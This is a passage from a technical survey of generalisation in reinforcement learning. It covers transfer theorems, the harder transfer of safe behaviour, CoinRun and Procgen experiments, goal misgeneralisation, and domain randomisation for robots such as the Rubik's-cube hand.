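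Malik and colleagues show that generalisation can require an extremely large number of queries even under a further condition that seems to make it easier. This condition, *Weak Proximity*, requires a single policy that is nearly optimal from the starting state in every environment. Each environment may also be easy to solve by itself, and the algorithm may query any state without having to reach it first. They construct families of environments that meet all these conditions and still require on the order of min(|A|^H, 2^d) queries to find a policy with a good average score. Here |A| is the number of actions, H is the number of steps, and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, that is about 10¹⁵ queries.

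An invented example shows where the difficulty comes from. An agent moves left or right twice. Environment A gives a reward of 1 for left-left and for right-right, and environment B gives 1 for left-right and for right-right. Right-right is optimal in both, but an algorithm that solves the environments separately may find left-left in A and left-right in B. Each is optimal in its own environment but earns no reward in the other. Two steps give only four paths to check, but 50 steps give 2⁵⁰.

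*Strong Proximity* does help. Under this condition, one policy is nearly optimal in every environment from every state. The example violates it because, after a first move to the left, no second move is right in both environments. Under Strong Proximity, an algorithm can choose one action at a time. It tries each action in a sample of environments, estimates the best value still attainable afterwards, and takes the action with the highest average estimate. This works because a single policy can come close to all the attainable values at once. With two actions, 50 steps, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about two million sampled environments per step. That is still a lot, but the number grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the length of the episode.

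The positive theorem also assumes that all the environments share the same deterministic transitions and that the algorithm can efficiently estimate the best value attainable in each. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting and expect the true dividing line to fall between their two conditions. The negative theorem describes a worst case, and the common solution may be easier to find in real tasks. But it does show that similar physics, similar rewards and a common solution are not enough to guarantee efficient generalisation. Strong Proximity allows rewards to differ by any amount, so tasks that look different may be easier to combine than similar-looking ones.

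### What a robust agent must know

Malik and colleagues count the work needed to find a policy, while Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to do well across many shifts. They measure performance by *regret*, the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the same conditions. The shifts are changes to the environment's variables, such as fixing one at some value, moving it by a constant or adding noise. In this report's terms, they can be new draws, out-of-range values or unvaried factors. Their theorem mostly doesn't cover new task families, because it assumes that the goal and the set of variables stay the same.

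Their main theorem is that if an agent has low regret under all such shifts, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate *causal model* of the environment. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the effect of changing one of them. As regret falls to zero, the reconstructed model becomes exact for every variable that affects the reward.

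The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns 1 for carrying an umbrella in rain, loses 1 for carrying it in dry weather and gets 0 for leaving it at home. It should carry the umbrella if the chance of rain is above one half. Now suppose the weather is forced to be dry a fraction p of the time, and p is raised until the agent leaves the umbrella at home. If that happens at p = 0.375, the original chance of rain was 0.8, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Repeating this with air pressure held low and then held high gives the chance of rain in each case. If the two chances differ, pressure affects rain, and the agent's choices have revealed a causal relation that it was never asked about.

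The theorem concerns the information in the policy as a whole, however the agent stores it, so the agent need not contain a separate module with a diagram of causes. The theorem also assumes that the agent copes with every mixture of these changes to every variable. An agent that copes only with different frictions may need much less causal information, and Richens and Everitt expect that such agents would reveal only part of the causal model.

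The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred, but this makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unknown shift is at least as hard. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the theorem excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments. The most important restriction is that the agent's decision can't change the part of the environment that determines its reward. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but pushing a puck moves it, so the theorem doesn't cover the robot arm or most other agents in this field. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims this extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

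If the result does carry over, the underdetermination concerns causes. Someone who has only seen records of pressure and rain generally can't tell whether pressure affects rain or rain affects pressure, because both explanations can fit the same records. More records of the same kind don't help. The learner needs data in which one variable was changed independently, or an additional assumption about how causes work. Domain randomisation supplies such changes only for the factors it varies.

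### Why safe behaviour may transfer worse

An agent may complete a new task but do so unsafely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this can happen because the right safe behaviour changes more sharply from task to task than the behaviour needed only to complete the task. They define safety as avoiding known dangers, such as a forbidden area, or handling trouble when it comes, such as a gust of wind.

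They treat learning as fitting a function from tasks to controllers. In training the agent sees the right controller for some tasks, and it has to infer the right one for a new task. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function f measures how sharply its output can change:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\ne y}\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert}{\lVert x-y\rVert}$$

The Lipschitz constant is the largest change in output per unit change in input. If the constant is 2, two tasks that differ by 0.1 have controllers that differ by at most 0.2. If it is 200, the controllers can differ by up to 20, and the nearest training task may be a poor guide.

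A small change in a drone's task can require a very different flight. If the target lies behind an obstacle, moving the target a few centimetres to the left hardly changes the direct route, but the safe route may switch from passing the obstacle on the right to passing it on the left.

Slutzky and colleagues prove a result for linear-quadratic control, which Fujinami and colleagues also studied. The next state is Ax + Bu + Dw for state x, control input u and disturbance w, and the reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu. The matrix Q defines the task by setting how much each deviation costs, and a controller K(Q) turns the state into an input. The "unsafe" controller maximises expected reward under random disturbances. The "safe" one maximises reward under the worst disturbances of limited total size. Under three conditions,

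$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\mathrm{safe}})\ge\frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2+4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert)}\,\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\mathrm{unsafe}})$$

The norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. α, which is between 0 and 1, measures how closely aligned the directions are in which A is largest, B is largest, and R is smallest.

With ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.243/‖A‖. For ‖A‖ = 0.05, the safe constant is at least 4.9 times the unsafe one. For ‖A‖ = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.81, so the theorem doesn't show that the safe constant is larger. The guarantee is therefore strongest for systems that settle quickly without control, because the ordinary controller makes only small corrections and changes little between tasks.

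The conditions are also restrictive. ‖A‖ must be well below 1, and A, B and D must be symmetric and commute with one another and with R, so that the proof can split the system into independent one-dimensional problems. A third, technical condition constrains the direction that determines α. Slutzky and colleagues therefore estimated the constants numerically for random systems, including 90 experiments that did not enforce these conditions, and found that the safe constant was consistently larger.

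They then tested whether this makes safe behaviour harder to learn. In each of three settings, a student network imitated either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, and then had to match its teacher on unseen tasks.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, student learns the controller | Safe | 1.21 ± 0.66 | 1,265.53 ± 310.44 |
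| | Unsafe | 13.21 ± 2.43 | 14.16 ± 2.43 |
| Linear system, student learns from sampled actions | Safe | 2.16 ± 0.83 | 4,018.10 ± 604.55 |
| | Unsafe | 1.36 ± 0.99 | 33.76 ± 9.61 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 ± 0.27 | 144.69 ± 15.57 |
| | Safe, handles disturbances | 0.71 ± 0.25 | 194.16 ± 35.73 |
| | Unsafe | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 24.81 ± 5.20 |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.48 ± 3.46 | 25.94 ± 4.10 |
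| | Unsafe | 15.77 ± 2.61 | 16.93 ± 2.14 |

Errors for the linear system and the quadcopter are mean squared relative errors multiplied by 10,000. For customer management, they are the percentage of actions that differ from the teacher's. The ± figures are standard deviations over repeated trials.

The linear systems in the table have ten state variables. When the student learned the controller directly, it trained on 64,000 tasks and was tested on 16,000 others drawn the same way. Its typical test error was about 36% of the controller's size with the safe teacher and 4% with the unsafe one. The safe teacher's student had fitted its training tasks more closely, so poor fitting can't explain the difference. The difference was even larger when the student learned from sampled actions, with 800 training tasks and 400 states per task.

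The result also held for 15 and 20 state variables. With 20, however, when the student learned the controller directly, its training error was higher with the safe teacher (188) than with the unsafe one (46). Part of the difference in error on unseen tasks, 1,463 against 47, may therefore reflect a worse fit in training.

The quadcopter experiment used a simulated 27-gram drone that had to fly to a target. Students trained on 30 targets and were tested on 10 others from the same flat grid. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another had trained against an adversary that pushed the drone with a force of up to 20% of its weight. The typical error on new targets was about 12% for the student that learned avoidance, 14% for the one that learned to handle disturbances and 5% for the one with the unsafe teacher. Slutzky and colleagues kept only runs in which the students had fitted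 their training data almost perfectly.

In the customer-management experiment, the agent created and updated records through a text-based web browser. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety rules in its instructions. These rules required, for example, a message to the user before saving personal data and a warning immediately before entering a phone number that did not have ten digits. The student was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters, very small by current standards. It never saw the rules and had to infer them from the teacher's actions on 24 task templates. On 6 other templates, the student's error rose by about 9 percentage points when the teacher had the safety rules and by about 1 point when it did not.

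These results support the claim that safe behaviour can be harder to transfer, but they measure how closely a student copies its teacher, not how often it hits a cube or breaks a rule. In the customer-management test, a useful warning counts as an error if its wording differs from the teacher's. That student also had a harder task than an agent that can read the rules. The unseen tasks are also close to the training tasks, since those for the linear system and the quadcopter are new draws, and the customer templates use the same browser and types of record. The experiments therefore show that safety can transfer worse over near shifts, but they don't test far ones.

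Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they study only imitation, not reinforcement learning. Their theory covers only the handling of disturbances in linear-quadratic control, for tasks that differ in Q, with R fixed. It also assumes that the student has learned the training tasks perfectly, so it doesn't cover the effects of limited data. They use the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for the difficulty of generalising and rely on earlier work to connect the two.

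### Where far transfer remains possible

These results don't rule out far transfer when tasks share structure that the agent has already learned. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse to their main theorem: an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to find the best policy for any goal defined over the same variables, without further data. The umbrella model would also work for deciding when to water a garden, if it includes the variables that affect the plants. This counts as a new task family here because the goal is different. A model of sliding pucks would not transfer to handling cloth in this way, because it has no variables for how cloth bends.

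A good representation can also make tasks more alike. Malik and colleagues give the example of driving in different countries, where road signs look different but often mean the same thing. If an agent could already translate images of signs into their meanings, the paper's positive theorem might apply. Usually the agent has to learn this representation from data, and the paper's negative theorem shows that doing so can be just as hard in the worst case.

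Slutzky and colleagues likewise suggest learning representations that simplify the relation between a task and its safe execution. How steep a function is can depend on how the task is described. For example, if a drone's input includes which side of the obstacle to pass, the drone no longer has to infer a sudden switch of sides from the target's coordinates.

In the ten-choice example, an agent that learned the shared rule in training gets all ten choices right, however unfamiliar the tasks look, if it recognises that the rule applies. The theorems do not establish how often real training produces such knowledge, so the only way to find out is to measure transfer between environments.

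## Controlled experiments in games and simulated control

Transfer is easiest to measure in a simulator, because the experimenter designed the training distribution and knows exactly what it contains. She can change one factor, keep everything else the same and attribute any drop in performance to that change. Simulated episodes also take little effort to run, so a test can include thousands of them, whereas Peng and colleagues had 28 trials on their real arm.

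### Values inside and outside the training range

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used six standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated two-legged robot walk 20 metres. They made three versions of each task, which differ in two or three physical parameters. The fixed version keeps every parameter at its default value. The random version redraws each parameter every episode from a range around the default, and the extreme version draws it from two bands just outside that range. The two-legged robot's friction, for example, is 0.8 in the fixed version, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 in the extreme version. Its motor power and body density are also out of range in every extreme episode, which makes the test harder than a change in friction alone.

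Packer and colleagues trained agents on one version of an environment, tested them on the same or another version, and summarised the success rates in three scores. "Default" is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the fixed version. "Interpolation" is the rate for agents trained and tested on the random version, so it measures success on new draws from the training distribution. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three rates: fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme. This score mixes two kinds of shift, because agents trained on the fixed version face changes in factors that never varied in training, while agents that go from random to extreme face values outside the range they trained on. A single low rate also lowers a geometric mean sharply. Rates of 80%, 80% and 10% give a score of 40%, although their ordinary average is 57%.

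They compared two plain reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed to generalise, each built on A2C or PPO. EPOpt trains mainly on the worst tenth of the episodes in each batch, so that the policy learns to handle difficult environments too. RL² uses a recurrent network that keeps its memory over two episodes in the same environment, so it can use what it learns about the physics in the first episode during the second. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks. Only the RL² agents in the table have networks with memory.

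| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

The plain algorithms did almost as well on new draws as on a single fixed environment, so ordinary domain randomisation was enough for this near shift. They did worse on extrapolation, by an amount that varied with the task. In pole balancing, A2C scored 100% on interpolation and 94% on extrapolation. With a one-legged hopping robot, PPO's score fell from 86% in the default setting to 40% on interpolation and 10% on extrapolation. The size of these drops depends partly on the design, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random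 one and fail in the extreme one.

Their main finding, that plain algorithms generalise better than specialised ones, is only partly right. EPOpt with PPO beat plain PPO on all three scores and had the best interpolation score of any agent. Adding EPOpt helped on the three tasks with continuous actions and hurt on the other three. Most of the other specialised agents failed to learn even the fixed version, so their low scores mainly reflect a problem with training. Chen and colleagues' theorems, which favour memory, assume that training finds the best policy, and here it usually didn't. RL² with A2C did learn the pendulum task, where it scored 99.8% on interpolation and 81.8% on extrapolation. In a few other cases, RL² learned the fixed version but still generalised badly.

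Training performance is a poor guide to which algorithm will perform best after a shift. Zhao and colleagues compared several algorithms on similar control tasks and found that the one with the highest training return was not the best when conditions changed.

### How many levels an agent needs

Games with automatically generated levels allow a different experiment, in which the distribution stays the same and only the number of training examples changes. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right. A random seed determines each level, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels, with the same total amount of play,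 and tested them on unseen levels.

| Training levels | Success on training levels (%) | Success on new levels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the generalisation gap is 33 percentage points, and it takes several thousand levels to bring it below 2. An agent that sees only 100 levels can do well on them by memorising what to do in each, and its training score does not reveal this. The number of levels needed also depends on the agent and the game. The table is for the better of two network designs, and the other, which was smaller, reached only 88% on new levels after training on 16,000. In a maze game that required memory, training on 16,000 mazes still left a gap of 12 points, which disappeared at about 128,000.

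Cobbe and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce the gap without adding levels. It helped to cover random parts of the picture with coloured rectangles, a technique they compare to domain randomisation. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than the standard techniques against overfitting. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' later argument that some randomness is useful when the agent can't be sure which environment it is in.

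Procgen, the benchmark on which Ghosh and colleagues tested their method, extended the approach to 16 games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap, and that larger networks generalised better. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, with the agents advancing after each success. The agents became competent on the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

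The same generator produces these test levels and the training levels, so the test levels are new draws. An agent that succeeds on 98% of new CoinRun levels has learned to handle everything the generator varies, such as the length and height of the sections and the frequency of obstacles. The test doesn't show whether the agent can handle changes to features that the generator keeps fixed.

Researchers still use Procgen, but recent work has questioned how they interpret its scores. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared trained agents in eight of the games with an agent that acts at random. The trained agents learned on 200 levels and were tested on 100 others. On the new levels, they clearly beat the random agent in five of the eight games. In Heist, a game about collecting keys and opening locks, the trained agent scored 2.88 on new levels and the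 random one 3.15, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Longer training raised the trained agent's score on the training levels to 6.94, well above the random agent's 3.54, but left its score on new levels unchanged.

Scores also depend on how the agent uses its learned probabilities to choose actions. In the game Miner, agents that sampled from these probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels, about five times the random score of 1.17. When the same agents always took their most probable action, they scored 0.60, worse than random. This may be because an agent without randomness repeats the same failing moves, like Ghosh and colleagues' agent that kept guessing the same wrong label, but Keshari did not isolate the cause. Always taking the most probable action gave better scores in some other games, so no single correction would make scores from the two methods comparable.

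Keshari's results come from a preprint by a single researcher with a small computing budget. Most of the agents trained for 8 million steps, about a third of what Procgen's designers recommend for easy levels, so agents trained for longer would probably score higher. Whatever the budget, a success rate of 67% on new levels is hard to interpret without a baseline showing how often an unskilled agent succeeds.

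### What happens when the coin moves

In every ordinary CoinRun level, the coin is at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and monsters, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal. They distinguish it from *capability failure*, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

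Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A simple program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

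The variety of levels didn't help because the coin's position was an unvaried factor, so no level separated the two goals. The 100,000 levels differ in their platforms, gaps and monsters, but in every one a policy that goes to the coin and a policy that goes right end at the same spot and earn the same reward. The two policies therefore have the same average return J, and another million such levels would not change this. Which one the agent learns then depends on which is easier for the network to learn, and going right is apparently easier than recognising a coin.

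When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often at test, and more random placement helped further. This is surprising because an agent loses little in training by ignoring the coin. If going right still gets the coin in 59% of the changed levels, as it did for Armstrong and colleagues' agent, ignoring the coin lowers the average success rate by only about 0.8 percentage points (41% of the 2%).

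Coin placement in training doesn't have to cover the whole level either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another CoinRun study, placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and its agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level, including positions outside the training range. This was probably because even modest variation made "go to the coin" a better policy than "go right".

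Other tasks needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent got better at mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. Two games are not enough to establish a general rule for how much variation is needed.

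Sometimes it isn't clear which goal is correct. In another maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line was tested with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had rewarded colour and shape together, so it provided no evidence about which one mattered.

An agent can also learn a wrong goal that matches the reward only imperfectly in training. In a game with keys and chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

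Looking inside the agent does not necessarily reveal which goal its policy follows. PPO trains the policy together with a *critic*, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, leaving the area where the critic's estimates were highest. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

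### Training against the hardest levels

The 2% result suggests that finding the levels that separate the intended goal from its substitutes, and training on them more often, could prevent this failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares domain randomisation with a method that does this automatically. The method, *minimax regret*, minimises the policy's largest regret across all available levels rather than maximising its average return. Regret is the policy's shortfall from the best policy for a level. In practice, an adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary can put the cheese somewhere else.

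Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about this difference, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training level out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average return. The first theorem shows that if training stops anywhere within 0.001 of the best average, it may produce this agent, which can fail badly when the cheese is usually elsewhere. The second shows that under minimax regret, a policy that can observe the whole level and is within 0.001 of the best solution loses at most 0.001 in every level, however rare. The first theorem doesn't show that training will produce the bad policy, and Langosco and colleagues' agents often did better than this worst case.

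In experiments with gridworlds (small worlds made of squares), domain randomisation produced goal misgeneralisation, while existing regret-based methods were more robust. These methods still failed in some cases, though the more advanced ones failed less often. They only approximate minimax regret, because they have to estimate regret and search for difficult levels with limited computing power.

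Minimax regret, like domain randomisation, can't cover a factor missing from the simulator. The adversary can move the cheese only if the simulator allows it, and the reward must be correct in the resulting levels. Minimax regret therefore improves on domain randomisation mainly when the important levels are possible in the simulator but rare.

Another approach is to change how the agent processes what it sees. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes agents that plan ahead while attending only to the parts of the world most relevant to the decision, and reports that this significantly improved performance outside the training tasks. A policy that ignores irrelevant details is unaffected when they change. In ordinary CoinRun, however, nothing in training shows that the end wall is irrelevant, so attention alone would probably not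 solve the moved-coin problem.

### No method is best for every kind of change

Most of the experiments so far changed either the physics or the layout of a level. A few benchmarks test the same methods under many different changes, so that researchers can check whether robustness to one carries over to another. Wibowo and colleagues draw on two of them, RL-ViGen (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) and Robust-Gymnasium (Gu and colleagues, 2025). RL-ViGen changes what the agent sees or controls, including colours, lighting, camera view, the structure of the scene and the robot's body. No method did best on all its tasks and types of change. Robust-Gymnasium disturbs observations, rewards, actions and the environment itself, and Gu and colleagues found substantial weaknesses in the methods they tested on it.

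Wibowo and colleagues also ran gridworld experiments with A2C, PPO and DQN, changing known components while the agents were interacting with the world. They measured the immediate drop in performance separately from a combined score covering performance before and after the change, recovery time and how much performance the agent regained. The ranking of the three algorithms depended on which component changed, and none was best throughout. The immediate drops are evidence about zero-shot transfer, but the recovery figures are not, because they measure adaptation after the change.

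This agrees with Packer and colleagues' finding that EPOpt helped in some tasks and hurt in others. The literature also covers some kinds of shift better than others. None of the studies Wibowo and colleagues selected for comparison tested a change in observation or in how the hardware or software computes the policy.

### Agents without prior knowledge

The agents in these experiments learned from scratch in small simulated worlds, so the experimenter can be certain that the coin's position never varied in training. The same test would be much harder to interpret with a pretrained model, which has probably seen many descriptions of games where players collect coins. It might therefore go for the coin even if its CoinRun training never separated the two goals.

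A pretrained agent can often also be given instructions. The CoinRun agent had to work out its goal from only pictures and a reward, whereas a language model can read an instruction to collect the coin wherever it is. This may remove some of the ambiguity, but an instruction can leave out details just as a training set can, and further training may still reward a habit that departs from the instruction. The experiments with small agents can't measure the net effect of these influences.

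The number of training levels needed is also unlikely to be the same for other agents. In CoinRun, it differed even between two small networks. An agent that starts with random weights has to learn to recognise platforms and monsters from the levels themselves, and a model that already recognises them might need far fewer levels.

These experiments also rarely test a new task family. Packer and colleagues kept the goals the same and changed only the physics, and the Procgen paper trained a separate agent for each game. An agent trained only on Miner cannot learn what Miner and Heist have in common, so we could infer little from its failure at Heist about an agent trained on thousands of different games.

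## Domain randomisation tested on physical robots

A real robot differs from its simulator in more ways than anyone can list, so each trial tests many shifts at once. Some differences involve factors that the designer varied in training, such as friction, and may amount to new draws from the training distribution. Others, such as the stretch in a worn cable, may be missing from the simulator. When the robot fails, it is usually unclear which difference caused the failure.

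Domain randomisation is older than deep learning. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace it to work from 1995 in which Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors while it learned. They say this was arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. Recent methods differ mainly by changing the simulator's own parameters.

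### Choosing what to vary

The designer first builds a simulator, then chooses which factors to vary based on the task. Muratore and colleagues point out that the mass of an idealised rolling ball makes no difference to its motion, while the length of a pendulum is crucial for balancing it. Work on walking robots usually varies the terrain and the contact between foot and ground, and drones benefit from simulated gusts of wind. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a few factors, because the computation needed to average over them grows exponentially with their number.

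*Visual randomisation* changes what the cameras show, such as textures, lighting and viewpoint. *Dynamics randomisation* changes how the robot and the objects move, through factors such as mass, friction, motor strength and delay. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) explain in *Crossing the Gap* that a policy needs to respond differently to the two kinds of change. It should ignore the colour of the table, because the right action is the same on every table, but it should take account of friction, because a slippery puck needs a gentler push. Neither method can replace the other, because visual randomisation trains a policy to disregard differences, while dynamics randomisation ideally trains it to detect them and adjust.

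Designers rarely redraw the factors at every step, because this can produce impossible events. For example, if the cubes in a simulated stack suddenly change size, they overlap or lose contact. But a simulator can apply a new random force at every step.

Dynamics randomisation is still common. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot with extra limbs, varies the robot's dynamics, its contacts, the noise in its sensors and the delay before an action takes effect (0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 milliseconds). *AdaptManip* (2026), which trains a Unitree G1 humanoid to lift and deliver boxes, varies the mass, size and centre of mass of the box and the friction between box and table. After a check in simulation, the G1 ran the resulting policies without further tuning.

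### Setting the ranges by hand

Researchers usually set randomisation ranges by trial and error. For a seven-jointed Sawyer arm, Valassakis and colleagues measured what they could, guessed friction from typical values for the materials, and used an optimiser to match the simulated arm's response to the real arm's. They then guessed a range for each parameter, ran a simple hand-written controller on both arms, and adjusted the ranges until the simulated movements varied about as much as the real ones. After training, they tested the policy on the real arm and, if necessary, changed the ranges and retrained, up to twice.

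The parameters were hard to tune because there were between 31 and 67 of them, depending on the task. The effect of each parameter depends on the values of the others, and some combinations make the simulator behave so wildly that the policy can't learn. Valassakis and colleagues argue that earlier papers often report only the final settings and understate the work needed to find them.

This procedure also complicates the term "zero-shot transfer". The policy never trains on real data, but the designer uses results from the real robot to choose the simulator it trains in. A fair account would include the number of real trials used for tuning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise recommends that researchers report how much real-world adaptation they allowed.

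Fitting the ranges to recordings from the real system, as in the method Fickinger and colleagues analysed, removes some of this guesswork. But even an accurate fit leaves out any effect the simulator cannot represent.

### Choosing the draws actively

Uniform sampling gives an easy range of settings as much training time as a hard range of the same width. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) show the drawback of this in *Active Domain Randomization*, using a simulated moon lander. They varied the strength of its main engine from 8 to 20, and landing was harder with weaker engines. An agent trained uniformly over the whole range failed with the weakest engines, while one trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the whole range.

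A designer usually doesn't know in advance which settings are hard, so the method trains a second learner to find them. This learner proposes a setting, and the agent runs both there and in a standard reference simulator. A classifier then predicts from the agent's behaviour which of the two it was in. The second learner earns more reward when the classifier is right, so it proposes settings in which the agent behaves differently than in the reference simulator. As the agent improves in those settings, its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish, and the second learner proposes others.

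In a simulated puck-pushing task with out-of-range friction and damping, the active method beat uniform sampling in all but one test region. Mehta and colleagues also report more consistent policies on real robot arms. However, the method uses unusual behaviour as a proxy for difficulty, and a good policy should push a slippery puck differently, so the classifier may flag a setting the agent already handles well. The designer must still supply the outer limits of each range.

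### Widening the ranges automatically

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) removed the need to set these limits by hand. Their method, *automatic domain randomisation*, gives each parameter i a lower bound φᵢᴸ and an upper bound φᵢᴴ, and the simulator draws the parameter's value uniformly between them. For training the policy, both bounds start at the value measured on the real robot, so the parameter does not vary at first. The bounds then move according to how well the policy performs.

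In this example of one update, which uses invented numbers, the cube's edge length initially ranges from 5.5 to 5.9 centimetres. The algorithm picks a parameter and one of its bounds at random, here the upper bound of the edge length. It sets the edge to 5.9 centimetres, draws every other parameter from its current range, runs the policy, and records how many goals the policy reaches. After 100 such runs at this bound, it averages the results. If the average is at least 20 goals, the upper bound rises to 6.0 centimetres. If the average is 10 or lower, the bound falls to 5.8, and otherwise it stays the same. The algorithm then clears the record and starts again.

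The algorithm mixes these tests with ordinary training episodes, in which it draws every parameter from its range. To measure how much variation the policy faces, Akkaya and colleagues use the entropy of the distribution, averaged over the d parameters:

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L)$$

If every range doubles in width, this number rises by log 2, or about 0.69.

The algorithm never checks the ranges against reality after the initial calibration. It widens them when the policy performs well in simulation, so the range for one parameter may grow far beyond what the real robot needs while the range for another stays too narrow. It also tests one bound at a time, so a policy can pass the tests for a large cube and for low friction without often encountering both extremes together. It can widen the ranges only for parameters that the designer has chosen to randomise.

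### The hand and the cube

Akkaya and colleagues first tested the method on a simpler task, in which a five-fingered robot hand turns a block to a series of target orientations. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand. All the simulated tests used the same manually set randomisation ranges.

| Policy | Training time | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
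|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| Automatic, early | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Automatic, middle | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| Automatic, late | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| Automatic, longer and larger run | Not given | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 |
| Automatic, best long run | Not given | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

The ± figures are standard errors. The fairest comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days, because they share every setting except the ranges. Their scores in simulation are almost the same, but the automatic method did about five times as well on the real hand. In the rest of the table, the policies with wider ranges also trained for longer, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the ranges and how much from the extra training.

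The best policy's ranges have an entropy at least 0.74 higher than the hand-set ones, which makes them a little over twice as wide on (geometric) average. In the theory of Chen and colleagues, widening a range that already contains the real system weakens the guarantee. But the real hand probably lay outside the narrower ranges in some respects, so widening them could help. Starting with narrow ranges and widening them gradually also matters. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges, the policies learned more slowly on wider ranges.

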